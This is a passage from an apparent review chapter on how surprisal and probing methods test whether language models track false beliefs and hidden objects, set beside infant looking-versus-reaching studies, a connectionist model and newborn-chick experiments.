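To turn this into a surprise test, an experimenter ends the story with "Sally looks for the marble in the" and compares the surprisal of "basket" with that of "box". With logarithms to base 2, surprisal comes in bits instead of nats. Suppose a model gives "basket" a probability of 0.30 and "box" 0.10. Its preference for the basket is the difference between the two surprisals:

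$$\log_2 \frac{p(\text{basket})}{p(\text{box})} = \log_2 \frac{0.30}{0.10} = 1.58 \text{ bits}$$

The model might favour "basket" for reasons unrelated to Sally, perhaps because the word comes first in the story or because marbles often go in baskets. The experimenter therefore needs a control story in which Sally watches Anne move the marble and then leaves, so that the right answer is "box".

| Invented example | "basket" | "box" | Preference for "basket" |
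|---|---|---|---|
| Sally misses the move | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.58 bits |
| Sally sees the move | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.32 bits |
| Difference | | | 1.26 bits |

Only the difference of 1.26 bits is evidence of whether the model takes Sally's knowledge into account, because a constant preference for the basket would appear in both stories and cancel out. Errors on beginnings and endings cancel out in a similar way in the four-video sets of IntPhys.

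Many studies report accuracy instead, counting a story as correct if the model gives the right word a higher probability than the wrong one. The model in the example gets the first story right and the second wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. A model that makes "basket" more likely by the same amount in every story also scores 50%, although its predictions don't depend on Sally's knowledge. On false-belief stories alone, both models would score 100%.

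The subtraction can't rule out every simpler explanation, because the two stories need slightly different words. A model would also show a difference if it had only learned that "while she is away" often precedes a search in the old place.

### The founding study and its replications

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, ran this kind of test on GPT-3 and on people. They wrote 12 new stories, so that they couldn't have been in the model's training data, and made 16 versions of each, 192 passages in all. The versions differ in whether the main character sees the object move, which location is mentioned first, which is mentioned last, and whether the final sentence mentions a belief ("Sean thinks the book is in the") or only an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the"). Every passage mentions each location twice.

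GPT-3's preference for the old location was weaker when the character had seen the move, as it should be (χ²(1) = 18.6, p < 0.001). The model gave the correct location the higher probability in 74.5% of the passages. How recently the text had mentioned each location had no reliable effect, so it doesn't explain the result. GPT-3 favoured the old location more when the text mentioned it first, but the balanced design cancels that preference. The smallest versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance.

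For comparison, 1,156 people each read one passage online and completed its last sentence. The researchers excluded all but 613, mainly because the others couldn't report where the object had started and ended up. Those 613 were right 82.7% of the time. Without any exclusions the figure was 55.8%, and among everyone who named one of the two locations it was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. Trott and colleagues defend the exclusions on the grounds that three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests that those participants weren't paying attention. This defence is reasonable, but the size of the gap between GPT-3 and people depends on the exclusions.

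The researchers also found that GPT-3's probabilities could not fully account for people's answers. What the character had seen still helped to predict those answers when the analysis included the probabilities.

OpenAI has since withdrawn that version of GPT-3. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 models whose weights are public. In 14 of them, the preference changed reliably with the character's knowledge, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about eight points. In a supplementary test, seven larger models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive to what the character knew, with accuracy from 57.8% to 73.4%. But no model's probabilities fully accounted for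 the effect of the character's knowledge on people. The sample leaves out the strongest commercial models, so the results don't show how well language models in general can do.

### The word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on the same passages and found a pattern that does not show up in average accuracy. The table gives their results for four sizes of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, at the end of the main phase of training.

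| Parameters | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The 13-billion-parameter model scores 94% on false-belief stories that end in "thinks", but only 19% when the character saw everything. It has apparently learned that "Sean thinks" tends to introduce something untrue, and it predicts the old location whether or not Sean has reason to expect the book there. V-JEPA 2's results with the falling ball showed a similar imbalance between the opening and the platform.

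A model could reasonably learn from text to expect a false belief after "thinks". A speaker who knows that Sean is right would normally say "Sean knows", so "Sean thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. Trott and colleagues report that people show the same bias in these passages, and its size is in the middle of the range for the 41 models. But what the character saw affected people more than it affected any of those models. The statistics of language could therefore explain how people respond to the verb, but on this evidence they don't fully explain how people respond to what the character knows.

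To test whether the verb causes the models' bias, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the internal states of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They took pairs of passages that differed only in the final phrase and subtracted the model's internal state for "goes to get" from its state for "thinks". They call this difference a think vector. They computed each vector from eleven stories and applied it while the model processed a twelfth, so it couldn't carry details of the story under test. Adding the vector when the passage used "goes to get" raised accuracy if the character had missed the move and lowered it if the character had seen the move. Subtracting it when the passage used "thinks" raised accuracy for characters who had seen the move. This worked best in the tenth to twelfth layers.

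Word association therefore influences the answers, but it can't explain all of them. The 32-billion-parameter model scores 83% and 75% on the two kinds of passage that end in "goes to get". The verb is the same in both, so a bias attached to it would raise one score and lower the other. The model must also be using something in the rest of the story. That might be a representation of what the character knows, or a cruder association with phrases such as "while he is away".

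### The character who moved the object

If a model attributes beliefs to particular people, its predictions should also be right for the character who moved the object. In one of the stories, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Marta knows where the wine is whether or not David saw her move it, so his absence shouldn't affect the model's predictions about her.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) replaced David with Marta in the last sentence. When the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model wrongly favoured the garage. In the researchers' statistical model, the word "thinks" accounted for about 3.2 bits of preference and David's knowledge for about 1.4 bits. David's knowledge should have no effect on the answer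 about Marta, yet its effect was slightly larger than the 1.26 bits in the worked example.

Given this result, a difference between the seen and unseen versions of a story in the basic test may show only that the model detects that somebody missed something, not that it links this ignorance to the right person. A stricter measure would subtract the shift for the character who moved the object from the shift for the character who was away.

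Rivière and colleagues also tested the model on facts, such as where the object was at the start and who had moved it. Accuracy on these questions generally rose earlier in training and reached a higher level than accuracy on beliefs. That order makes sense if predicting a belief depends on first representing the events. But the model could not reliably complete "The person who put the shovel in the toolbox was" and favoured the character who later moved the shovel. So it could often predict the first character's belief but not reliably report what that character had done. The researchers suggest that its performance may reflect several overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to reason about beliefs.

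### Ullman's altered stories

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks at the level of nine-year-old children, and suggested that theory of mind, the ability to reason about others' mental states, may have emerged by itself in language models. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman changed two of Kosinski's stories so that the character would know the truth. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out.

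| Story | Alteration | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| | Sam can't read | 98% |
| | A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
| | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat in a basket | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
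| | Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
| | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

In Kosinski's original version of the popcorn story, GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. With the transparent bag, the right answer became "popcorn", but the model's prediction hardly changed. When the final sentence was instead about what Sam loves eating, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58%, but an extra space before one sentence made "chocolate" more likely than "popcorn".

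Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we can reasonably conclude that it hasn't learned to multiply, despite its 99% score.

The transparent-box alteration is less convincing than some others, because when John returns to the room he may briefly still believe what he believed when he left. Ullman addresses this by reporting that the errors persisted even when John looked carefully around the room.

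*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of Kosinski's 40 tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios for them. The final version of Kosinski's paper, published in 2024, includes true-belief controls. A model solves a task only if it gets all eight of its scenarios right, which random guessing between two answers would achieve about once in 256 attempts. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) recount in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. These controls would expose a model that always expects a false belief, but they don't show how a model would handle kinds of alterations that the tasks leave out.

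Another reply is that the models may fail at something simpler than reasoning about beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story in small steps to find where models go wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Many of the errors disappear when the text spells out such implications, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The failures are therefore weaker evidence against the claim that models can represent a belief once they have the relevant facts, but they still count against the claim that models track beliefs through a story, because that requires inferring what each character can see without being told.

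Kosinski also argued that either the standard tests are valid and language models have a theory of mind, or the models lack one and psychologists must rethink tests they have used for decades. Ullman rejects both options because a test can work well for people but poorly for machines, which might pass it by a different process. To investigate this experimentally, Trott and colleagues recommend a strategy from research on animals, which uses many different observable situations that should all lead to the same prediction. For example, closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head all prevent seeing. A model that predicts a character's ignorance in each case, including cases with unfamiliar wording, is less likely to be relying on one phrase.

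### How later models handle the alterations

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because his own stories might have been in the models' training data. Most of the models tested are reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before answering. Each answer received no, half or full credit, based partly on its justification. The table shows averages of the published scores.

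| Model | Ten questions on the other alterations | Four questions on transparent containers and "on" instead of "in" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

These models did far better than GPT-3.5 on most alterations, and reasoning helped Claude. In one test, Jake had put toys in a shoe box and labelled it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, but it changed its answer when the researchers asked why.

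Nearly every model failed on the two remaining alterations. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, without considering that he would see the flower when he came in. De Haan and colleagues think that the models fail because the difference is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Claude's remark fits at least as well with a simpler explanation, that the model recognised a familiar type of story and gave the familiar answer. Each alteration was tested with only two questions, too few to show which explanation is right. All the models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so current systems may not fail in the same way.

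GPT-5 also relies on published findings when it predicts what people will say. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave it a story in which a violin moves between two of four containers and asked how average participants would answer. GPT-5 predicted that 80–85% would choose the original container, but 59–71% actually did. It mentioned research findings in 46–62% of its reasoning traces, though those studies typically used two containers. The result shows that new wording alone can't remove the influence of a famous experiment. Because the task was to predict people's answers rather than solve the story, it leaves open whether GPT-5 solves false-belief stories from memory.

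The same worry applies in a weaker form to the surprisal studies. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the OLMo training data and found none of the 192 passages, which rules out memorised answers to them. But the passages closely follow the plot of the Sally story, and a model may have learned that plot.

### Boxes, moves and copied answers

The state of the described world is a simpler subject because it does not depend on any character's point of view. In 2023 Kim and Schuster introduced a test with seven boxes. The text lists what is in each box, then describes between one and twelve operations, such as moving a key from one box to another. The model then has to state what each box contains. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) uses the same test.

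A model can answer some of these questions by copying from the opening list, because a box that no operation affects keeps its original contents. Kim and Schuster therefore report these cases separately and count only answers about boxes whose contents changed as evidence of tracking. They also compare each model with a strong random baseline, since some guesses are much more likely to be right than others.

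In the original study, only models of the GPT-3.5 generation, which had trained on a lot of computer code, tracked changes without special training. In the later comparison, models with additional training on code did better, which supports the idea that code helps. Programs may offer good practice because a variable keeps its value until a line changes it.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) disputes earlier work, which it says implied that tracking needs at least about 7 billion parameters with 2 trillion tokens of code, or 13 billion with 500 billion extra tokens of code. It finds that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track objects in naturalistic stories, and that people are far from perfect at it. It argues that abstract labels such as "Box 1" make the older task unlike ordinary reading. This criticism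 is fair, so a model that fails the boxes task may still be able to follow a story. But natural stories contain more clues to where things are likely to be, so tests that use them need especially careful controls for guessing.

### Reading and editing a model's internal state

A correct prediction doesn't show whether the model represents what is in the box. In 2021 Li, Nye and Andreas looked for such a representation in two language models, BART and T5, which they trained on descriptions of liquids in beakers and on text adventures. Probes on the models' internal states could recover much of the current situation, such as which beakers were empty.

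They then edited those states. They ran the model on a passage that emptied the first beaker and on another that emptied the second, and copied the second beaker's internal representation from the run where it was emptied into the other run. The model's continuations became more consistent with both beakers being empty, although neither passage said so. Unlike the probes, this edit shows that the model uses the information when it continues the text. However, the part of BART and T5 that they examined processes a whole passage at once, like V-JEPA's encoder. A beaker's representation at its first mention can already reflect what happens to it ten sentences later, so the result doesn't show that the model updates its states step by step.

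In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how models update what they track. They trained models to predict where each of several objects ends up after a series of rearrangements, as in a game with cups. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it would run out of them in a long game if it followed the cups one move at a time. The models learned two other methods.

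In the associative method, the network combines neighbouring moves into larger ones. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so eight moves become four, then two, then one, in three rounds. Combining 64 moves takes only six rounds. The other method starts with a shortcut called parity. Every swap of two objects changes an even arrangement into an odd one or the reverse, so counting the swaps rules out half of the possible final orders, leaving three of the six when there are three objects. The network then combines moves in a similar way to choose among the remaining orders.

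To test these descriptions, the researchers copied internal states from a run on one series of moves into a run on another and observed where in the network this changed the answer. The pattern across layers and positions matched what the two methods would produce. Models that learned the associative method tended to generalise better to longer series. These experiments show that transformers can learn to compute a changing hidden state efficiently. But the models were trained directly on the rearrangement task, so the experiments don't show that a model trained on ordinary text does this when it processes a story.

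Researchers have also read and edited models' representations of beliefs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2024 experiments by Zhu and others on two models with 7 billion parameters. Linear probes could distinguish what a story's protagonist believes from what an all-knowing reader would believe. Shifting the models' internal states along the directions the probes found changed their performance on belief tasks. The representation of the all-knowing reader's view was fairly stable, but that of the protagonist's belief shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt, so the fragility is partly in the representations and not only in how the models express their answers.

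### Looking back at the text

A language model can still use the sentence about the marble being put in the basket as long as that sentence fits in its context, whereas a person watching a stage can't look at the toy again once the screen is up. The model may therefore compute the hidden fact only when the question comes.

Researchers have found this kind of look-up for questions that need no updating. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarises an analysis of LLaMA-7B on lists such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", which end with a question about one box. About forty attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words, copy the object from the sentence about that box. Other heads supply that sentence's position. Nothing in these lists moves, so copying is enough. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026)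 points out that, except in small models built for the purpose, research on mechanisms had covered only such fixed pairings, not how models update them.

Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a more elaborate form of look-up for beliefs. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes about a container. The mechanism has roughly these steps:

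1. As the model processes the story, it gives each character, object and drink a marker for its order in the text, such as "first character" or "second object".
2. It stores the markers of a character and an object together with the drink that belongs to them.
3. When the question names a character and an object, the model uses their markers to find the matching drink's marker, and then uses that marker to retrieve the word for the drink.

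If the story adds that one character can see the other, the model creates another marker for this relation. It uses the marker to retrieve what the observed character did and add it to the observer's beliefs.

The researchers tested each step by swapping the model's internal states between runs on different stories. When they swapped only the component holding the order markers, the answer changed to the drink the swapped markers pointed to. The model therefore uses the markers to produce its answer. But the characters in these stories fill different containers, so one can be unaware of what the other did without holding an outdated belief about a moved object. The model may or may not use the same mechanism in the Sally story.

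Lookbacks fall between keeping a running record and starting from scratch. The model links characters, objects and drinks as it processes the story, but retrieves that information only when it answers.

Surprisal at the end of a text can't show whether a model kept track of a fact while reading or worked it out at the end. Suppose a key goes from box 3 to box 5 and then to box 2. A model that updates its record of the key after each move will predict box 2, and so will a model that searches backwards for the last sentence about the key. Questions about a box's complete contents make the search harder, because the model must combine several additions and removals, but it could still do that at the end.

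A sharper test is possible because models such as GPT-3 and Llama process text from left to right, so the internal state at a given word can't depend on anything later. An experimenter could insert a neutral sentence between the last move and the question, and look for the key's current location in the states at that sentence's words. Any information found there can't be a response to the question. To test whether the model relies on this information, the experimenter could edit it and see whether the answer changed. Alternatively, the experimenter could block the model from using the sentences about the moves when it answers the question, while leaving the neutral sentence available. If the answer was still correct, the model must have carried the location forward.

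A model that finds Sally's departure, compares it with the time of the move and predicts a search in the basket has inferred a fact that the text never stated, so recomputing the answer isn't a trick in the way that responding to "thinks" is. The use claim from the first section, that a subject uses retained information to form its expectations, can therefore hold for a model that works everything out at the last moment. It remains unproven that the model represents the marble, or Sally's belief about it, during the sentences that mention neither.

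## Do passive surprise and active responses measure the same knowledge?

A language model that gives a low probability to the wrong ending of a story won't necessarily answer a question about the story correctly. Psychologists have long seen a similar mismatch in children. Where children look suggests that they know things about hidden objects months or even years before their actions do. Acting may be too difficult to reveal what the children know, or looking may require less knowledge than psychologists have assumed.

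### Looking comes before searching

| Age | Situation | What children do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | A ball rolls behind a screen towards a wall | Look longer if it turns up beyond the wall |
| 3.5 months | A screen swings through the place of a hidden box | Look longer than at a possible swing |
| 5 months | The lights go out on an object within reach | Reach for it in the dark |
| 8 months | A cover hides a toy completely | Begin to retrieve it |
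| 8–12 months | A toy moves to a new hiding place | Often search in the old place |
| 2 years | A ball rolls behind a screen and stops at a barrier | Don't know where to search |

In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) set out to explain why infants' looking shows signs of object permanence months before they first search successfully for hidden objects. Even after infants start to search, they make the A-not-B error, which Piaget discovered. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it, usually several times. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches, but the infant still searches at A.

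Whether infants make the error depends on how long they have to wait. In a 1985 study by Adele Diamond, infants younger than seven and a half months made the error after delays of less than two seconds, while 12-month-olds could wait more than ten seconds without making it. Infants sometimes look at B while reaching for A, and when the look and the reach differ, the look is more often correct. In looking-time versions of the task, infants of 8 to 12 months also detected impossible events after delays at which they would have searched in the wrong place.

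Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, tested 153 two-year-olds on four search tasks adapted from looking-time experiments with infants. In one task, an experimenter inserted a shelf that blocked a ball's path before the ball fell behind a screen, and the children failed to search in the correct place. In another, they didn't take into account whether the experimenter had inserted or removed a shelf before dropping a toy.

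Berthier and others used a horizontal version in 2000. A ball rolls down a ramp, passes behind a screen with doors in it and stops at a partly visible barrier. To get the ball, the child only has to open the door next to the barrier, and experimenters first check that each child can open the doors and find a toy. Several laboratories have found that two-year-olds don't know which door to open. Yet in a 1992 experiment by Spelke and others, infants of two and a half months looked longer when a ball that had rolled behind a screen appeared on the far side of a wall.

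In the looking test, the experimenter removes the screen and shows the outcome, so the infant only has to detect that something doesn't fit, whereas in the search task, the child has to work out where the ball is before seeing it. A child might recognise a wrong outcome without being able to predict the right one, just as someone can recognise a misspelled word without being able to spell it. The toddlers' failures therefore don't refute the infant results, but they count against describing those results as evidence that infants have general knowledge that solid things stop each other.

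### Three accounts of the gap

According to the action-demand account, infants know that the hidden toy is there but can't yet carry out the search. Removing a cloth to get a toy means acting on one object to reach another, and psychologists such as Diamond argued that infants younger than about eight months can't organise such a sequence. They also argued that infants make the A-not-B error because they can't suppress a reach that has succeeded before. The results from dark rooms fit this account, since a five-month-old can reach directly for an object in the dark without removing anything. Smith and Thelen report that 10-month-olds, who typically search at A, could search correctly at B if they stood for that trial instead of sitting. Standing up can't have taught them anything about objects, so errors made while sitting don't prove that infants lack the knowledge.

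Other results are hard to reconcile with this account. Infants make the A-not-B error even if they have only watched the toy being hidden and revealed at A, without reaching for it. Opening a door is easy for two-year-olds.

Munakata and colleagues prefer a graded account, in which an infant can represent a hidden object weakly or strongly. A weak representation is enough for the infant to find an empty floor unexpected when the screen comes down. Reaching needs a stronger one, perhaps because it takes more effort or because infants have had less practice at it. The account can also explain reaching in the dark. When a cloth covers a toy, the sight of the cloth competes with the infant's memory of the toy, but in the dark there is no competing sight.

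According to the separate-knowledge account, looking and reaching draw on different representations. Some neuroscientists think that one visual pathway mainly identifies objects while another guides action, so an infant might be able to keep track of a hidden object in one pathway before the other. A related proposal distinguishes active memory, which is neural activity that continues after the object is gone, from latent memory, which is a change in the connections between neurons that affects how they respond later. In a later model by Munakata, the A-not-B error arises when latent traces of earlier trials favour A and the still-developing active memory of the toy at B is too weak to overcome them.

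As described in the first section, five-month-olds have detected violations in a looking task after a delay of three or four minutes, while infants two or three months older fail to search after a few seconds. This is hard to reconcile with a simple graded account, in which a single fading representation supports both responses. That representation would have to last for minutes and yet within seconds become too weak to guide a reach. A latent trace that affects looking but can't start a search would explain this better.

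### The same action with and without a screen

Munakata and colleagues tested the action-demand account by comparing searches for visible and hidden toys that required the same action. In the first of three experiments, parents taught seven-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. The experimenter then placed a transparent or opaque screen in front of the far end of the towel, sometimes with a toy there and sometimes without. If infants know that the toy is behind the opaque screen and can pull the towel, they should pull more often when there is a toy, with either screen.

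Twelve infants completed each experiment. The table gives the average number of retrievals in seven trials. In trials without a toy, pulling the towel or pushing the button counts as a retrieval.

| Action | Transparent screen: toy / no toy | Opaque screen: toy / no toy | Difference made by the toy: transparent / opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a towel | 5.1 / 2.3 | 3.2 / 2.5 | 2.75 / 0.67 |
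| Pushing a button, after practice with visible toys | 3.8 / 2.8 | 2.8 / 3.0 | 0.92 / −0.17 |
| Pushing a button, after practice without toys | 4.7 / 2.9 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 1.75 / 0.08 |

The button experiments addressed two objections. An infant might mistake the opaque screen for a wall that a toy can't pass through, or might keep pulling the towel only while it can see the toy approach. With the button, one push dropped a ledge and the toy slid under the screen. The third experiment also gave infants equal practice with both screens before any toy appeared, in case they had learned to associate the action with visible toys. In both button experiments, the presence of a hidden toy made almost no difference.

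Lack of motivation doesn't explain the result well either, because the infants were willing to act. In the third experiment, they pushed the button about half the time when the screen was opaque, whether or not there was a toy behind it.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the consistent pattern suggests. Munakata and colleagues used one-sided tests, which are defensible because they had predicted the direction of the effect. With two-sided tests, only the third experiment would reach the usual 5% threshold. They also excluded 28 infants who didn't learn the action. Still, the experiments are good evidence that difficulty with the action is not the whole explanation. But the experiments don't rule out that remembering the toy while performing the action overloads an infant's memory or attention. Munakata and colleagues concede that such accounts could fit the data, but object that they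 don't explain how memory or attention improves.

### A network that predicts before it reaches

Munakata and colleagues built a neural network to show that the graded account could work. The network learns to predict where a ball and a barrier will be in a row of seven positions. Seven of its 14 input units represent the barrier and seven represent the ball. When the barrier passes in front of the ball, the ball's unit switches off, so the input no longer contains any sign of the ball.

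The network repeats the same steps throughout an event:

1. The input activates 15 internal units through adjustable connections.
2. The internal units also receive a blended record of their own earlier activity.
3. They produce a prediction of the next input.
4. The program compares this prediction with what follows and adjusts the connections to reduce the squared error.

If $h(t)$ is the internal activity at step $t$, the record is

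$$c(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c(t-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h(t)$$

Without renewal, each view loses half its weight in this record at every step, so less than 1% would remain after seven steps. The network therefore has to learn connections that keep renewing the ball's signal while the barrier hides the ball.

The barrier covers the ball for three to seven steps and then moves away to reveal it. In other training events, the barrier makes the same movements with no ball behind it. While the barrier is in place, both kinds of event look identical, so the network can't predict whether a ball will appear unless it retains information from before. Munakata and colleagues measure this as

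$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{predicted ball after a ball was hidden} - \text{predicted ball after none was}$$

Sensitivity grew gradually with training and was higher for short occlusions than for long ones. To see how the network represented the ball, the researchers subtracted its internal activity in an event without a ball from its activity in the matching event with one. After 100 rounds of training, the remaining pattern was clear while the ball was visible but faint once it was hidden. With more training, the pattern for the hidden ball came to resemble the one for the visible ball.

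They then added a second output to represent reaching. It used the same internal units and also learned to predict the ball's position, but it started training later and learned at a tenth of the speed. Partway through training, the original output distinguished events with a hidden ball from events with no ball, while the reaching output distinguished ball from no ball only when the ball was visible. Seven-month-olds show the same pattern. They look longer when a hidden object turns out to be missing, but they retrieve only visible toys, not hidden ones.

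A stronger memory can be enough to make an unchanged action system succeed. The researchers stopped part of the network from learning when the reaching output first became slightly sensitive to hidden balls. When they froze the reaching output and let the internal representation keep developing, reaching for hidden balls improved about as much as in a normal network. When they froze the representation and let only the reaching output learn, reaching improved less, and long occlusions remained much harder than short ones.

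The model shows that the graded account is possible, but it provides little evidence that infants work this way. The designers made the reaching output slow, so its late success follows from the design. That output also only makes a second prediction, without reaching for anything. The freezing experiments are more informative because nobody programmed their results directly.

The network also did not learn a fully general rule of object permanence. Another version, trained on 30 objects, did almost as well on five new ones built from the same features. But in simulations by Gary Marcus, such networks appeared to fail when a barrier came from the other side or an object was hidden in a new position. Munakata and colleagues reply that infants have much richer experience than their network.

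V-JEPA 2, a current video model, shows a similar pattern when it predicts a scene with a hidden moving ball. The predicted features usually resembled a scene without a ball, but subtracting a control revealed a weak trace of it. A robot that acted on whichever scene the prediction resembled most would usually behave as if the ball were gone, even though the prediction still contained some information about it.

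### Acting on a surprise

Looking and acting agree better when the infant can explore the object that behaved strangely. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, describe a 2015 study by Stahl and Feigenson in which infants of 10 to 12 months could play with a toy they had just watched or a new one. They mostly explored the new toy if the familiar one had behaved normally, but mostly explored the familiar one if it had seemed to pass through a wall. Eleven-month-olds also tended to drop a toy that had seemed to float and to bang one that had seemed to pass through a wall.

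Perez and Feigenson wanted to know whether infants were looking for an explanation or simply aroused. They had 11-month-olds watch a toy roll down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a red wall whose top was visible. The experimenter then removed the screen to show the toy either in front of the wall or beyond it. Next, she turned the wall around to show some infants that it was solid and others that it had a hole big enough for the toy. Finally, each infant had 30 seconds with that toy and a new one.

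| What infants saw | Number of infants | Time exploring the familiar toy minus the new toy |
|---|---|---|
| Toy stopped by a solid wall | 22 | +0.1 s |
| Toy beyond a solid wall | 24 | +3.8 s |
| Toy beyond a wall with a hole | 20 | −1.6 s |
| The same, with new infants | 20 | −0.1 s |

Showing infants the hole removed their preference for the surprising toy, although they had already looked just as long at its unexpected position. The replication was less conclusive, because the difference between the infants shown the hole and those shown the solid wall only just reached the 5% significance threshold. But infants who looked longer at the hole later spent less time on the surprising toy, while looking longer at the solid wall had no such effect. Neither general arousal nor interest in the wall itself would explain this difference.

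The evidence is mixed on whether infants can use an explanation given after a surprising event. Perez and Feigenson cite a 2016 study by Wang and Goldman in which 12-month-olds used new information if they received it before the event but apparently not if they received it after. The two studies may differ in how easy the explanation was to recognise.

These experiments show that surprise can guide what an infant does next, but they don't test whether the infant can search for a hidden toy, because the toy is in plain view by the time the infant explores it. An infant could react to the strange outcome even if it couldn't have indicated, by reaching or in words, where the toy was while the screen hid it.

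### Chicks that stand by the right screen

Newly hatched chicks follow the first moving object they see, so their approach is an active response that needs no training. Justin Wood's laboratory hatches chicks in the dark and raises them among video screens, which lets researchers control everything the chicks see. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, a preprint by Wood, Ullman and others, describes two experiments of this kind. The following details come from a blog post about the preprint, *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*.

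In one experiment, chicks spent four days with a single virtual object and never saw anything pass behind anything else. In the test, the object moved behind one of two virtual screens. For about the first 30 seconds, all eight chicks spent more time near that screen than near the other. If each chick had favoured a screen at random, the chance of all eight favouring the correct one would have been 1 in 256.

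A chick could pass this test by standing where the object was last visible. In a harder version, a screen moved to the object in the middle of the room, covered it and returned to its place at the side. Seven of the eight chicks stayed near that screen for about 15 seconds. The object was last visible in the middle of the room, so these chicks must have used more than its last visible location, perhaps the last movement they saw.

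In the other experiment, the chicks saw thousands of occlusions before the test. The object was always behind the screen where it had disappeared for four chicks, and always behind the opposite screen for another four. All eight still approached the screen where it had disappeared, and the two groups didn't differ. With so few chicks, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the chicks raised with the switching object clearly hadn't learned to go to the other side.

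The preprint mainly attributes this to built-in tendencies of the brain's learning system. The blog post suggests a simpler explanation, which its author calls a hunch. A fixed circuit in the brainstem might record how likely each part of the visual field is to contain something worth approaching, and shift this record when things move. Such a circuit wouldn't have to learn that objects persist, but it would still retain information about where the object went. The chicks would therefore still have the ability, and only the account of its origin would change.

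The experiment also shows how an active measure might miss an expectation. After thousands of switches, some part of a chick's brain might predict that the object will appear on the opposite side, while an inborn tendency still sends the chick to the side where the object vanished. Measuring where the chicks stand can't detect that prediction. Detecting it would require a surprise test, in which the screens come down and a response other than approach shows which outcome the chick expected.

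### Reading probabilities and asking questions

For language models, the nearest equivalent of looking time is the probability a model assigns to a word or sentence, and the nearest equivalent of a search is an answer to a question. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared these two measures within the same models.

To test whether a model has learned that a verb agrees with its subject, we can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". We can also quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. To answer well, the model has to interpret the question and report what it would predict after the phrase. A model that did this perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

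Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), and distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they measured probabilities directly and with three different prompts. With few exceptions, the direct measurement gave the best results. The prompted answers correlated more weakly with the direct measurement as the task and prompt became less like ordinary next-word prediction.

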